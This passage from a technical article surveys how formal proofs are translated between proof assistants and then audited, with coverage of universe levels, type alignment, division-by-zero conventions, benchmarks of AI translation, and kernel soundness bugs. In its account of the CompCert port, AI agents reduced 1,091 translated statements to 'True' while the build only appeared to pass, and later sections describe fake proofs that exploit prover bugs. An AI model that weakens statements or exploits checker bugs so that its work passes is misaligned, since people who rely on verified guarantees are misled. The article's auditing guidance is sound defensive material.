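- imax(i, j + 1) = max(i, j + 1)

The first equation makes Prop impredicative, which means a proposition can quantify over all propositions, including itself. For example, "every proposition p implies itself" quantifies over Prop, which is an element of U₁. The statement has level imax(1, 0) = 0, so it is a proposition too. A predicative system such as Agda uses max instead of imax, so the statement has level 1 there.

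Lean definitions can also leave levels as variables, so that one definition of lists works in every universe. Dedukti then has to recognise that max(a, b) and max(b, a) are the same level, but a rewrite rule that swaps the two arguments would swap them forever. Blanqui and Vaishnav use a normal form discovered by Yoan Géran, in which every level is the maximum of a set of simple terms, some of which count only if certain variables are not zero. For example, imax(a, b) is the maximum of b and "a, if b is not 0". Blanqui and Vaishnav number the variables so that Dedukti can sort each set into a fixed order. They prove that two levels are equivalent exactly when their translations are the same by conversion.

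Substituting actual levels into a general definition requires two further rules, which are not confluent. The result is correct only if the checker always tries one rule before the other. All current Dedukti checkers support this ordering, but it becomes part of the trust base.

### What the translation to Dedukti guarantees

Blanqui and Vaishnav's main theorem says that the translation from Lean⁻ to Dedukti is sound. If Γ ⊢ t : A in Lean⁻, then

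Σ, |Γ| ⊢ |t| : ‖A‖

in Dedukti, where Σ is the set of symbols and rules that encode Lean. The theorem depends on two properties of Lean⁻. All types of a given term must be the same by conversion, and two universes must be the same only if their levels are equivalent. The result therefore covers the parts of Lean⁻ for which these properties hold.

Nobody has yet proved them for all of Lean. Mario Carneiro's 2019 thesis contained a proof, but it turned out to be wrong. *Definitional Inversion, Without Normalisation* (2026), by Carneiro, Thierry Coquand and others, proves them for a smaller theory with natural numbers and equality. The results were checked in Agda, Lean and Rocq, and Anthropic's AI system Claude helped carry the structure of the proofs from one system to another. Machine checking is worthwhile here because Thiré also found an error in an earlier soundness proof for a related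 translation into Dedukti.

Conservativity remains open for the step into Dedukti. It would follow from an existing theorem if rewriting always terminates in the encoding, and Blanqui and Vaishnav mention a different encoding that would not need this condition. For the earlier step, from Lean to Lean⁻, they rely on a machine-checked proof about a more general translation. Vaishnav, more cautiously, notes that Lean is technically not a conservative extension of Lean⁻, because Lean proves that any two proofs of a proposition are equal, which has to be assumed in Lean⁻. With that assumption added, Lean⁻ should prove every statement in its language that Lean proves, but Vaishnav's argument for this relies on a conjecture about the translation.

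In practice, soundness is enough to export a theorem, and the bigger obstacle is the size of the output. Lean2dk, the tool for the second step, can translate low-level parts of the standard library, such as its module on classical logic, but the Dedukti files are 100 to 1,000 times larger than Lean's compiled files, probably because they contain repeated terms written out in full. Lean2dk also does not yet handle Lean's built-in arithmetic on large numbers.

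### Removing impredicativity for Agda

Many proofs from an impredicative system do not need impredicativity. Let id be the proof that every proposition implies itself, and suppose another proof applies id to the statement of id. If every proposition is assigned level 0, this fails in a predicative system, because the statement of id must have level 1. But if id has a variable level, the proof can apply the version of id for level 1 propositions to the version for level 0 propositions.

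Thiago Felicissimo and Frédéric Blanqui automated this method in a tool called Predicativize, which they describe in *Sharing proofs with predicative theories through universe-polymorphic elaboration* (2023). The tool gives each universe in a proof an unknown level, collects the equations that the levels must satisfy, and looks for the most general solution. They used it to bring proofs from Matita's library into Agda, including one of Fermat's little theorem. The method fails if the equations have no solution, which happens when a proof requires impredicativity, and it can also miss solutions.

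### Importing Lean directly into Rocq

Rocq is a better match for Lean than Dedukti is. It has an optional universe of proof-irrelevant propositions, called SProp, and a setting that provides a limited form of K-like reduction. Gaëtan Gilbert's importer relies on both, so it can leave Lean's conversions in place and have Rocq's kernel check the proofs. However, Vaishnav notes that few other proof assistants support K-like reduction because, together with an impredicative Prop, it can make computation run forever.

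Universes still cause trouble because a level variable in Lean can stand for the level of Prop or for a higher one, and the importer has to create separate Rocq definitions for these cases. *Alpha Announcement*, Gilbert's description of the first version, gives the example of psum, a type that combines two others. It has two level variables, so Rocq may need four versions of it. The importer creates the extra versions only when a later definition uses them.

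Rocq's *package coq-lean-import* (2025) provides the older importer, for Lean 3 and Coq 8.20 (Rocq was then called Coq). Rocq's package index lists the current importer, which works with Rocq 9.1, as version 0.0.1.

The importer has already supported a large translation in the opposite direction. Gross (2026), in *Autotranslation of Logical Foundations from Rocq to Lean*, reports that an AI system translated the 1,276 theorem statements of a Rocq textbook on program verification into Lean. The project then imported the Lean versions into Rocq, where the AI system had to prove each one equivalent to the original. It succeeded with 1,237 statements, or 97%. The other 39 depended on six difficult definitions, and the system could finish them only after people had solved those. The translation is about 60,000 lines of Lean, and the equivalence proofs are about 720,000 lines of Rocq. These proofs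 are about the imported copies, so the trust base includes the importer. The strict test also favours Lean definitions that copy the structure of the Rocq ones, even where a Lean user would write them differently.

Without such proofs, errors in the statements can go unnoticed. In *Minif2f in Rocq*, Viennot, Baudart and colleagues used language models to translate 488 competition-style problems into Rocq. They obtained 478 translated statements, and experts who examined 150 of them found three mistakes. Using a language model to translate proofs is less risky, because the target kernel rejects invalid proofs. In *Babel-formal*, Stoskopf, Cohen and Tabareau test this with 117 lemmas from Lean and Rocq. A model reads the low-level proof term from one system and writes a proof script for the other. The method needs matching definitions in both systems, but no training examples of translated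 proofs.

### Why Rocq to HOL is harder

Blanqui and Gontard consider a translation from Rocq to HOL Light significantly harder than their own in the opposite direction, for two reasons.

First, a translator has to write out a proof of every equality that Rocq checks by conversion, as in Thiré's export to OpenTheory.

Second, a translator has to eliminate universes and dependent types, and nobody knows how to do this in general. In simple cases it is easy. The translator can replace a function that returns an element of the type "settings up to m" with one that returns an ordinary number v, and add a theorem that v ≤ m. But suppose a controller's configuration is a pair of numbers in one operating mode and a list of names in another. In Rocq, one function can take the mode and return a configuration of the appropriate type. HOL types can't depend on the mode, so the translator has to define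 a larger type containing both kinds of configuration and restrict every theorem to the appropriate part. If the function works for types in every universe, no single HOL type is large enough.

HOL Light's encoding of ℝⁿ has similar limits because the dimension is a type rather than a number, and HOL cannot quantify over types inside a formula. One therefore cannot directly prove a theorem by induction on the dimension. Blanqui and Gontard had to prove in Rocq that this encoding matches the usual vectors of length n.

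### Axioms that contradict the target

Adding the axioms of one consistent system to another can make the result inconsistent. For example, the HOL Light import relies on three axioms, about functions, propositions and choice, which together imply that every proposition is true or false. These principles are harmless in HOL, but Blanqui and Gontard point out that Herman Geuvers proved them inconsistent with older versions of Coq.

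The conflict involved Set, Coq's universe of data types such as numbers. Set was then impredicative, meaning that a data type could be defined by quantifying over all data types, including itself. With classical logic and choice together, one can define a function that assigns "true" or "false" to each proposition, so a data type with two elements can represent all propositions. In an impredicative Set, one can then reproduce a self-referential paradox and prove ⊥. Coq's developers made Set predicative by default in version 8.0, partly so that users could add classical axioms safely. Before that change, the kernel could have accepted an import from HOL Light with these axioms, but users could then also have proved in Coq that the valve routine returns 130.

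An encoding can introduce a contradiction even if nobody adds an axiom. The first translator from Coq to Dedukti merged all universes into one, so its encoding had a type of all types. Blanqui and Vaishnav note that this encoding is inconsistent. The translator's successor distinguishes the universes.

The usual way to rule out a contradiction is to find a model in which all the axioms hold. Vaishnav used this test on an axiom that would have simplified Lean4Less. The axiom says that if two dependent function types over the same inputs are equal, then their output types are equal for each input. It fails in a model of Lean in which types of the same size are equal. Suppose the inputs are 0 and 1. One function type has two possible outputs for input 0 and one for input 1, and the other has one for input 0 and two for input 1. Each type contains two functions, so the types are equal in the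 model, although their output types for input 0 have different sizes. Vaishnav left the axiom out and had Lean4Less prove the equalities it needed case by case.

### When the target is weaker

The target logic may also be too weak for the proof. Carneiro's thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean* (2019), compares Lean's strength with that of ZFC plus inaccessible cardinals. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size so large that the sets built in the stages below it form a model of ZFC. Lean's universes play a similar role. For any particular n, Lean proves that ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals has a model. Conversely, Carneiro argued that Lean is consistent if ZFC is consistent with the axioms "there are at least n inaccessible cardinals" for every n. That argument used the faulty proof about types, so it needs repair.

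The comparison is about Lean with its three standard axioms. Carneiro (2025) explains in *Lean4Lean* that the kernel by itself implements a theory without these axioms, and logicians have studied that theory less.

HOL is much weaker than ZFC, which proves that HOL has a model. Lean therefore proves Cons(HOL), but if HOL is consistent, it cannot prove Cons(HOL), by Gödel's second theorem. A sound translation from Lean to HOL therefore cannot leave all arithmetical statements unchanged, because it would then turn Lean's proof of Cons(HOL) into an HOL proof.

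This limits translations of the whole system, but most individual proofs use only a fraction of Lean's strength. The valve guarantee needs little more than induction. If its Lean proof mentions high universes, that is probably because the library's lemmas are very general. A translator can try to replace those lemmas with simpler versions.

If a proof needs the extra strength, engineers can still encode Lean itself in HOL. They can represent Lean's statements and rules as data and check a particular Lean proof by calculation. This gives a theorem that Lean proves A, and deriving A itself from that theorem requires an assumption about Lean.

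For the valve's bound, it is enough to assume that Lean is consistent, because Lean could verify any run that broke the bound. HOL can carry out this reasoning, so it proves

Cons(Lean) → "every returned value is at most 100"

For halting, HOL needs the stronger assumption that Lean is 1-consistent. In both cases the engineers still trust Lean, but the assumption now appears in the HOL theorem, where an auditor can see it.

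## Making the translated theorem speak of the right objects

A translation can be correct at every step and still yield an unusable theorem. If the engineers translate the valve's bound literally from HOL Light to Rocq, the resulting theorem is about num, a new Rocq type that represents HOL Light's natural numbers. Rocq treats num as unrelated to nat, the natural number type it already has, so the theorem doesn't apply to programs that use nat.

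A literal translation also adds axioms. For the natural numbers alone, the tools that Blanqui and Gontard use produce five axioms. One declares num, two declare functions into and out of it, and two state equations about those functions. Alignment removes these axioms and the duplicate type.

### Replacing a type

In HOL Light, every new type is a copy of part of an existing one. The natural numbers are a copy of part of the infinite type of individuals. HOL Light picks a starting individual and a successor function that never returns to it, and lets P(a) mean that one can reach the individual a from the start. The type num comes with a function dest from numbers to individuals, a function mk in the other direction, and two axioms:

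- For every number b, mk(dest(b)) = b.
- For every individual a, P(a) is true exactly when dest(mk(a)) = a.

HOL Light's later theorems depend only on these equations and those of later definitions, so any type with functions that satisfy them can replace num. To align num with nat, a user defines mk and dest for nat in Rocq, proves both equations, and lists the replacements in a file. Running the translation again then replaces num with nat in every theorem.

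Blanqui and Gontard shorten the proof by using the choice operator to define mk as the inverse of dest. They then only need to define dest and prove that it maps different numbers to different individuals and that its values are exactly the individuals that satisfy P. For nat, dest(n) is the individual reached from the start in n steps.

If Rocq has no counterpart for a HOL Light type, a generic construction can supply one by pairing each object a with a proof of P(a). This removes the axioms, but the theorems are still about a copy of the HOL Light type.

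### Replacing addition

Let Q(g) mean that a function g satisfies the two equations for addition, for all m and n:

- g(0, n) = n
- g(m + 1, n) = g(m, n) + 1

HOL Light defines addition as εQ, the function that the choice operator picks from those that satisfy Q. (It also passes 43, the character code of "+", as an argument to distinguish functions with the same equations but different names. The proof can ignore this argument.) Rocq defines addition as a recursive program, add. Replacing one with the other requires proving that add = εQ.

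The proof uses a simple lemma. If an object a satisfies Q, and every object that satisfies Q equals a, then a = εQ.

1. Rocq computes add(0, n) to n and add(m + 1, n) to add(m, n) + 1. Both equations therefore hold by conversion, and add satisfies Q.
2. Let g be any function that satisfies Q. Then g(0, n) = n = add(0, n). If g(m, n) = add(m, n), then g(m + 1, n) = g(m, n) + 1 = add(m, n) + 1 = add(m + 1, n). By induction, g and add agree on all inputs. Functional extensionality, one of the import's three axioms, makes them equal.
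3. By the lemma, add = εQ.

Step 2 is necessary because ε could otherwise have picked a different function that also satisfies Q.

Most alignments follow a pattern like this, so Blanqui and Gontard wrote Rocq tactics (small proof-building programs) to automate them.

| Kind of HOL Light definition | Aligned | How the tactics did |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive functions, such as addition | 72 | Worked for 71, though some needed extra steps because of the Rocq function chosen |
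| Inductive types, such as lists | 6 | Worked for 5 |
| Inductive predicates, such as "this set is finite" | 33 | Proved 18 in one line and 6 with some manual steps; the other 9 needed more work or a different method |

Before the tactics existed, aligning the type of lists took about 50 lines. All the alignments take about 8,000 lines of Rocq, which is tiny compared with the 91 gigabytes of generated proofs. The failures mostly involved definitions that refer to each other or nest one type inside another, such as a logical term that contains a list of terms.

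### The real numbers

HOL Light and Rocq construct the real numbers so differently that nobody could match them equation by equation. HOL Light starts with functions f on the natural numbers that are nearly additive, which means that for some bound B,

|m × f(n) − n × f(m)| ≤ B × (m + n) for all m and n

The ratios f(n)/n then converge to a real number. For example, if f(n) is n√2 rounded down, they converge to √2. HOL Light treats f and g as the same non-negative real if f(n) − g(n) stays bounded. It then represents every real as a pair (x, y) of non-negative reals, standing for x − y. Rocq's standard library instead builds its reals on top of constructive reals.

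The alignment relies on a classical theorem that any two complete ordered fields are isomorphic. An ordered field has addition, multiplication, division by nonzero numbers, and an order that fits with them. It is complete if every nonempty set with an upper bound has a least one. The idea of the proof is short:

1. Each field contains 0 and 1, and therefore a copy of the fractions. Match the two copies.
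2. By completeness, every number x in the first field is the least upper bound of the fractions below it.
3. Match x with the least upper bound of the same fractions in the second field. This match is one-to-one and preserves order, addition and multiplication.

Blanqui and Gontard first translated HOL Light's construction of the reals into Rocq with the generic construction for types, which required no new axioms. They then proved that both the translated reals and Rocq's own reals are complete ordered fields. They took the isomorphism between the two from an existing Rocq library written for the proof of the four colour theorem.

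A one-to-one match alone would not be enough. If it exchanged 2 and 3 and left everything else in place, HOL Light's theorem 1 + 1 = 2 would become 1 + 1 = 3. An isomorphism also preserves the operations, which made it possible to align addition, multiplication and the rest.

### Same name, different object

Advanced mathematics brings more mismatches. Rocq lacked the ratio test, for example, which says that a series of vectors converges if, from some point on, each vector is shorter than the previous one by a fixed factor. Importing it in usable form took about 500 lines of further alignment.

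One problem was that HOL Light measures a vector's length with the Euclidean norm, whereas Rocq's analysis library uses the largest absolute value of any coordinate. The vector (100, 100) therefore has length about 141 in HOL Light and 100 in Rocq. A tool that matched the two norms by name would turn some true theorems into false ones. Alignment prevents this because it requires a proof that the norms are equal, which nobody can give. Blanqui and Gontard therefore defined the Euclidean norm in Rocq and proved inequalities that relate it to the library's norm.

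The dimension in the imported ratio test is still a type, as in HOL Light, where an infinite type counts as dimension 1. To apply the test to vectors of length n, the user first has to apply the theorem that matches the two kinds of vector.

The translation also can't replace objects that have no name. HOL Light has no name for the type of complex numbers and uses ℝ² instead, so its theorems about complex numbers become theorems about pairs of reals in Rocq.

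### Transfer between representations

Alignment replaces equals with equals, but two representations often only correspond to each other, even within a single proof assistant. Rocq's type nat, for example, is unary, so 100 is the successor operation applied 100 times to zero. This makes induction easy but calculation slow, so programs that calculate with large numbers use binary.

Suppose the engineers have proved for nat that halving shrinks any reading above 100, and want the same theorem for binary numbers, where halving just drops the last digit. Let value(y) be the unary number that the binary number y represents. They need two facts:

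- value(drop(y)) = half(value(y))
- y < z in binary exactly when value(y) < value(z) in unary

Now let y be a binary number above 100. By the second fact, value(y) is above 100, so half(value(y)) < value(y) by the unary theorem. Then value(drop(y)) < value(y) by the first fact, so drop(y) < y by the second.

Parametricity is a general method for producing such proofs automatically. It assigns to each type a relation between old and new objects, such as "y is a binary form of x". Two functions are related if they give related results for related inputs. Once someone has proved that the basic operations are related, a program can relate any statement built from them to its counterpart by following the statement's structure. *Proofs for Free in the λΠ-Calculus Modulo Theory* (Traversié, 2024) recounts how John Reynolds introduced the idea in the study of programming languages and how later work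 extended it to the type theories of proof assistants.

Traversié adapts the method to Dedukti for cases where one type is only part of another. To turn theorems about natural numbers into theorems about integers, the translation replaces each natural number x with an integer x and a proof that x ≥ 0. The theorem "x + 1 ≥ 0 for every natural number x" becomes "x + 1 ≥ 0 for every integer x such that x ≥ 0". Without the added condition, the theorem would be false for integers such as −5. The condition corresponds to the formula δ(x) in a logician's interpretation.

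The relation between the types determines which theorems transfer. If the binary type allows leading zeros, 101 and 0101 both represent 5. The halving theorem still transfers, because it only compares values. But "x + 0 = x" does not transfer if binary addition removes leading zeros, because 0101 + 0 is then 101, a different string of digits from 0101.

If each number has exactly one binary form, the two types are equivalent, meaning there are functions in both directions that undo each other. The univalence axiom, which Vladimir Voevodsky proposed, makes equivalent types equal. One can then turn any theorem about nat into one about the binary type by rewriting along this equality. However, any addition in the new theorem converts its inputs to unary, adds them and converts the result back. One still has to prove that the fast binary addition gives the same results.

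Univalence also contradicts proof irrelevance for equality. The type with two elements, true and false, is equivalent to itself in two ways, by leaving the elements alone or by swapping them. Univalence turns these into two proofs that the type equals itself. Casting "true" along the first gives "true", and casting it along the second gives "false". But proof irrelevance makes the two proofs equal, so true = false. Adding univalence for Lean's ordinary equality would therefore make Lean inconsistent. The same is true of Rocq once it has the axioms for HOL Light imports, because they include propositional extensionality, which implies proof irrelevance.

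In *Trocq*, Cohen, Crance and Mahboubi present a Rocq tool that avoids univalence where possible and also accepts relations weaker than equivalence. Blanqui and Gontard suggest using the tool to restate the ratio test with a number as the dimension.

Proof repair changes the proof itself. Talia Ringer and colleagues, in *Proof Repair across Type Equivalences* (2021), describe a Rocq tool that rewrites a proof about an old type into one about an equivalent new type, so that developers can delete the old type. Moving from unary to binary numbers takes extra work because a unary proof can rely on Rocq computing (m + 1) + n to (m + n) + 1, but binary addition doesn't compute this way. The repaired proof has to cite a theorem wherever the original relied on conversion, as a translation from Rocq to HOL would.

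### Division by zero

Suppose a new version of the valve routine computes its setting from the demand d and the capacity c, both natural numbers, rounding down:

setting = 100 × d / c

The engineers want to prove that the setting is at most 100 whenever d ≤ c. If c is positive, this is easy, because 100 × d ≤ 100 × c. If c is 0, then d is also 0, and the result depends on the value the prover assigns to 0 / 0.

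| Convention | Used by | Effect when c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Division by zero gives 0 | Lean, Isabelle/HOL, Rocq's natural numbers | The setting is 0, so the theorem holds for every capacity |
| The value is unspecified | OpenTheory's standard library | Nobody can prove the bound without assuming c > 0 |
| The prover rejects the expression | PVS, Agda's standard library | The engineers have to show that c is not 0 before they can use the division |

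Processors also have different conventions for unsigned division by zero. A 64-bit Arm processor returns 0, an x86 processor raises an exception, and a 64-bit RISC-V processor returns the largest 64-bit number, 2^64 − 1. If the engineers use Lean's division to describe a RISC-V controller, Lean will accept a proof that the setting is at most 100 for every capacity, but the controller would compute a setting of about 18 quintillion when the capacity is 0.

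Moving the theorem from PVS to Lean is safe because the PVS version already assumes that the capacity c is greater than 0, and it remains true in Lean. The theorem doesn't cover a capacity of 0, but a reader can see that from the statement.

In the other direction, a Lean theorem that covers c = 0 depends on Lean's convention for division by zero. A literal translation would carry over Lean's division, which might differ from the target's at 0. Restricting the theorem to c > 0 solves this, because all the conventions agree there.

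An unspecified value can also block alignment. Suppose a prover defines division as εQ, where Q describes only the results for nonzero divisors. Many functions satisfy Q but differ at 0, so step 2 of the proof for addition fails, and nobody can prove that the target's division is the one ε picks. A translator can instead prove the theorem for every function that satisfies Q, as an OpenTheory package does, and then apply it to the target's division. Division on the real numbers has the same problem, since the laws of a complete ordered field do not determine 1/0.

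The engineers can avoid the problem by changing the routine to check the capacity first and return 0 if it is 0. The routine then divides only when c is positive, so the theorem means the same in every prover and on every processor.

Other operations have similar conventions. In HOL Light, a sum over a set is 0 if infinitely many of its terms are nonzero. A theorem that a total is at most 100 can therefore be true merely because the sum has infinitely many nonzero terms.

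### Translation by language models

A language model can write a statement directly in terms of the target's own numbers and functions, without alignment proofs. But then nobody has proved that the new statement matches the original, and the target's kernel checks only the proof of the new one.

*ITPEval* (Wu, George and Anandkumar, 2026) tested five models on all 12 directions of translation between Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light. Each model had one attempt per file and no feedback from the prover. The best, GPT-5.5, produced statements that the target prover accepted 29.1% of the time and complete proofs 10.5% of the time. It translated 29.7% of the proofs in self-contained files, which build on the benchmark by Stoskopf and colleagues, but only 5.2% of those in files that depended on a library. Whether the two systems had similar logics made little difference. The hard part for models,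 as for the HOL Light import, was matching one library to another.

Acceptance shows only that a statement is well-formed. To test for the right meaning as well, Wu and colleagues took 322 accepted Lean translations of competition problems and searched automatically for proofs that each one implied the reference statement and was implied by it. They found both proofs for 174, or 54%. GPT-5.5 passed this test for only 10 of its 29 accepted statements, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did far worse on acceptance overall, passed for 62 of 74.

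The 54% is a lower bound, because the search missed some equivalent statements. In one problem, the reference statement is x − y = 14,238 over the integers, but a model used natural-number subtraction, which returns 0 whenever y is larger than x. The two versions are equivalent, because natural-number subtraction can give 14,238 only if x exceeds y by that amount, but Wu and colleagues class the model's version as strictly weaker. It would have been weaker if the equation had been x − y = 0, because it would then be true whenever x ≤ y.

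We can infer little from these acceptance rates about agents that can run the prover, read its errors and try again. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used such agents to port CompCert from Rocq to Lean. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that compiled programs behave as the C source allows. One expert directed the agents for about six weeks, and only three of the expert's 1,071 messages suggested technical solutions. The agents completed all 4,908 proof obligations on the project's list, using no axioms beyond Lean's standard three.

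The agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements, leaving most proofs for later. An audit by other agents found that 1,091 statements had become simply "True". Lean would have accepted a trivial proof of each. The project had appeared to build successfully, but the main file imported none of the translated modules, so Lean had not compiled them.

Two errors survived the audits, and the agents discovered them only when they tried to write the proofs:

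- A theorem about floating-point numbers had lost its assumptions about the number format. The agents found a format for which the new statement was false.
- A conversion from single to double precision left out a step that adjusts the number to the new format. The number 1.0, converted to double precision and then to an integer, came out as 0.

In both cases the faulty translation made a statement false, so no proof could succeed. An error that makes a statement too weak instead makes it easier to prove, so proof attempts could not have exposed the 1,091 statements that had become "True".

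A definition can weaken a theorem in the same way. CompCert's theorem does not cover what a program does after it breaks the rules of C. If the Lean description of C treated too many programs as breaking the rules, the theorem would cover fewer programs but would still have a proof. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would not detect this, so protection against it depends on comparing the description with the Rocq source.

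Some objects also had to change. Lean cannot define infinite sequences of events as data in the way Rocq does, so the agents represented them as functions from positions to events. In Lean, two such functions with the same events are equal, whereas in Rocq two such sequences are not automatically equal. The agents kept Rocq's separate relation for "has the same events" and proved how it corresponds to equality in Lean. For floating-point arithmetic, the port uses Lean's own model instead of the Rocq library's, and Wang and colleagues found no theorem in the port that relates the two. The evidence that they agree comes from tests, in which the 202 functions that the project compared, including the floating-point ones, gave identical results on 37.4 million inputs.

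When a port keeps the structure of the original, a program can compare the statements. *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026) describes a port from Isabelle/HOL in which each Lean file has the same definitions and theorems in the same order as the original. A tool parsed both versions and found all 548 pairs of statements identical, apart from a fixed list of renamings. This check would have caught a statement that had turned into "True", but it relies on each renamed symbol having the same meaning as its counterpart. *Lean2Isabelle* treats translating the statement as a separate step, so one can test how well a model rebuilds a proof from a statement already known to be right.

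A stronger option is to prove each match, as in the textbook translation that Gross announced. *lf-lean*, the company Theorem's own account of the project, explains what the AI system had to prove. Two data types match if they are isomorphic, and two values match if the isomorphism maps one to the other. This test is useless for statements, because any two true statements imply each other, so "True" would count as a correct translation of "my C++ compiler is correct". Theorem therefore requires the parts of a statement to match as well. If a Rocq statement applies F to A and B, the Lean version must apply some F′ to A′ and B′, where A matches A′, B matches B′, and F and F′ give matching results for all matching inputs.

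The AI system did better when it worked on one statement at a time and could rely on matches it had already proved. In Theorem's tests, it never succeeded when it attempted more than nine dependencies at once. People spent about 15 hours on the six statements it could not handle. The proofs assume an axiom that equates Rocq's ordinary propositions with the proof-irrelevant propositions the importer uses to represent Lean's, so the trust base includes that axiom as well as the importer.

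## Checking a guarantee after the move

Suppose a tool or an AI system has translated the engineers' valve guarantee into Lean, and Lean's editor shows two blue check marks beside it. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the marks mean that the kernel accepted a proof of the statement from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. They don't show what those axioms are, or whether the definitions describe the valve. To find out, an auditor lists the axioms, unfolds the definitions in the final statement, rechecks the proof with an independent checker, and records whatever people joined by hand.

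Many published proofs have had no such audit. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. The next month, Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) pointed out that nobody had yet systematically run the necessary tests on them.

### Listing the axioms

A Lean command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through its lemmas. An ordinary theorem uses at most Lean's three standard axioms, which concern equivalent propositions, choice, and quotients (types made by treating certain elements as equal).

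The list of axioms shows whether a theorem depends on an unfinished proof. Lean users can leave a gap in a proof with the keyword "sorry", which Lean records as an axiom. The blue marks still appear if the gap is in a lemma from another part of the project, so the valve theorem could have them and still depend on an unproved claim about halving.

For a translated theorem, the list also shows what the translator added, such as the five axioms that a literal import of HOL Light's natural numbers adds to Rocq. The auditor has to replace each one with a proof or find a reason to believe it is consistent with the target's other axioms. In Dedukti, the list must also include the rewrite rules.

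Lean can also run compiled code to do a calculation and accept the answer as an axiom, which adds the compiler to the trust base. Since version 4.29, each such calculation has its own axiom in the list. Bugs outside the kernel can also make a fake proof look valid. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that the security company Trail of Bits found by using GPT-5.6 to review Lean's code. The bug was in a low-level function that cuts up strings, and it allowed a tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem with blue marks. The kernel was not at fault, and listing the axioms exposes the fake.

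### Unfolding the definitions

Next, the auditor replaces each defined symbol in the final statement with its definition until only familiar notions from the target's library remain. For the valve, the auditor reads the definitions of Run, the type of readings, and any division or subtraction, and checks what each operation returns in unusual cases. Alignment shortens this work because the statement then uses the library's own numbers.

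Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) wrote a misleading version in Lean that replaces the conjecture's equation with a subtraction. In Lean's natural numbers, 3 + 3 − 20 is 0, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfy this version for 20, as they do for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks in an online tool accepted the proof, which used no extra axioms. Of the 999,998 even numbers tested, 3 + 3 gave the right sum only for 6. Evaluating a definition on a few small cases is therefore a quick supplement to reading it.

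Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* compares audit steps on seven small Lean files. One contains a genuine proof, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one appears to prove that 1 is prime. All seven build without an error. Listing the axioms catches two of the misleading files, and rechecking the proof catches a third, which bypasses the kernel. The other three rely on misleading definitions or types. They pass both Lean's kernel and a separate one, and only reading the definitions reveals the problem.

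### When the screen shows a different theorem

Even a careful reader sees only what the prover prints, and the printing code is not part of the kernel. Kubota explains on a mailing list that Freek Wiedijk introduced the term "Pollack-consistency", after the computer scientist Randy Pollack, for a prover's ability to correctly read back the formulas it has printed. A prover without this property can display a different statement from the one it proved.

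HOL Light, for example, accepts any string of characters as the name of a constant. Someone could use this to fake the valve's bound:

1. Define a constant whose name is the 14 characters "setting <= 100", and define its value as "true".
2. Prove that the constant is true, which takes one step.
3. Print the theorem. The screen shows ⊢ setting <= 100.

If the user types this text back in, HOL Light parses it as an unproved comparison between two numbers. The kernel has worked correctly and the list of axioms is unchanged, but the fake appears in the list of definitions.

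According to Carneiro in *Metamath Zero*, a surprisingly large number of proof assistants can't reliably print a statement and read it back as the same statement. Passing this test isn't enough, because a prover could print "true" as "false" and make the same swap when reading. It is safest to inspect the statement in a raw form that doesn't use the source file's notation. Some external checkers for Lean can print this form. Inspecting it matters more after a translation, because the names come from another system and may already mean something else in the target.

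### Rechecking the proof

The simplest recheck is to run the same kernel again on the stored proofs. In Lean, this catches theorems that a program added to the system without sending them to the kernel. Finding an error in the kernel itself requires a different checker. The main one for Lean is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

Translating a proof into another system also rechecks it, which can reveal bugs in the source system. Taprogge, Blanqui and Steen (2026), in *Formal Verification of Proofs from Automated Theorem Provers for Higher-Order Logic*, extended the automated prover Leo-III to write its proofs for Lambdapi. The prototype reconstructs about 80% of the proof steps automatically, and the work uncovered several bugs in Leo-III.

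Proof assistants have long had soundness bugs. In 2015, Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu reported that Isabelle/HOL accepted a circular definition because its test for circularity did not follow dependencies through types. A user could declare a truth value c without defining it, define a type T whose elements are "true" and c, and then define c as "T has more than one element". If c is true, T has only one element, so c is false. If c is false, T has two elements, so c is true.

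In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short derivation of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour. According to De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), the kernel dropped some arguments without checking them when it processed certain data types defined in terms of other data types. A program could put a badly formed term in one of those arguments and send the definition directly to the kernel. Listing the proof's axioms would not have revealed the problem, because the contradiction uses none, according to VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-72844* (2026), the public security record of the bug.

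Kumar's proof also passed nanoda, but only a week-old version. That version checked the arguments that Lean's kernel had missed, but it had an unrelated bug in how it checked access to a field of a structure. The proof used both this bug and the one in Lean's kernel. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

| Bug | How people found it | Would a second checker have caught it? |
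|---|---|---|
| Coq, 2015: the fast evaluator confused values of data types with more than 256 constructors | Coq's developers found it | Yes, if it computed in a different way |
| Isabelle/HOL, 2015: circular definitions through types | Kunčar and Popescu studied the rules for definitions | HOL Light would have refused the definitions during an import |
| Lean, July 2026: a stray variable inside a definition | Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes; even Lean's own kernel caught it when run separately from the malicious program |
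| Lean, July 2026: the Collatz bug | Kumar published the false proof | The current nanoda, yes; the week-old nanoda and lean4lean, no |
| Lean, summer 2026: a failure to recognise that some universe levels can reduce to Prop | OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI system for cybersecurity | Nanoda, yes |

The details of the two July fixes come from the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

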